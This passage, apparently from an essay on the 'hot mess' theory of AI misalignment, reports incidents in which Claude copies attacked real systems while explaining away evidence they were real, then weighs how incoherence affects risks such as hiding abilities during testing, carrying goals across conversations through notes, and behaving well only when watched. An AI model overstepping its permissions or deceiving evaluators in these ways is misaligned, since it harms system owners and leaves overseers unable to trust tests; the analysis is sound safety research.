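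In each run, a single copy of Claude worked on its assigned exercise for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt by the copies to hide what they had done. It attributes the harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real.

This behaviour was coherent within each run, but it depended on chance and context. One model stopped its attack after correctly inferring that its environment was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Another became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it had no permission. The models' inconsistency did not prevent the incidents, and it may have made them harder to foresee, since Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

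Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. If we treat the exercise as a single test that a model passes by avoiding harm, error incoherence rises from 0.2 for the older model to 0.7 for the newer ones. The newer models are safer in this exercise because they cause harm less often, and the rise in error incoherence is a by-product of that.

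All this harm fell far short of a catastrophe, so the incidents don't refute the first premise. But they weaken the case for it, because a single run can do more harm the longer it lasts and the more access people give it. Copies without stable preferences of their own can also share a goal if someone gives them all the same instructions, as the 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof did.

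### Which risks fall and which rise

Prompt-dependence should reduce the risk from plans that need many separate conversations to work together. For example, a model that hides its abilities during testing in order to misuse them after release must have the same goal in both settings. If the model's preferences must support a plan in all 20 conversations, and they do so in each with an independent probability of 90%, the plan succeeds only about 12% of the time.

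This protection weakens if the model can pass messages between conversations. A model that keeps notes can write a goal into its own later prompts, and its sensitivity to context will then help preserve the goal. The protection also depends on how much the prompts differ. Gemma's default assistant has nearly the same preferences in thousands of conversations, so a flaw in its values could affect most of those conversations, even if the other personas are very different.

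A model is easier to misuse when the prompt determines its preferences. Gemma's probe scores for harmful and harmless tasks reversed when researchers prompted it with a cruel persona, and someone intending harm could write a similar prompt. A model would resist such a prompt if its values were stable and good, but stable, bad values would make it dangerous even without one.

Incoherence also makes tests before release less informative, because they can miss harmful behavior that only rare prompts trigger. Suppose a model behaves harmfully under one prompt in 10,000. A thousand tests with randomly chosen prompts have less than a 10% chance of finding the problem, and a million conversations after release would produce about 100 harmful ones. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent but misaligned system might seem cooperative until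 it turned on people. That expectation is plausible when mistakes happen often under ordinary prompts. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that a very clever coherent system could pretend to be incoherent, so visible inconsistency would not rule out the danger Sohl-Dickstein feared.

This is why Ajayi and colleagues treat coherence as a condition of trust. If a system's choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in another, we can't rely on it in untested situations. They also require the system's values to be reasonable. Coherence makes good behaviour in tests better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, unless the system behaves well only because it knows people are watching.

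Accidents are likely to become more common as people give unreliable systems more to do. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that this is the more pressing danger, and that frequent small failures could overwhelm a society before any system schemes against it. Its main evidence is a series of cloud-computing outages that it attributes to AI coding tools, which is weak support for such a large claim. But according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein also takes seriously the possibility of losing control of many incoherent systems.

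Incoherence would also make it easier to drain a dangerous system's resources with money pumps, as Goldstein imagines. Andrews cites experiments in which researchers exploited language models with money pumps and Dutch books. However, thieves could use the same methods on harmless systems.
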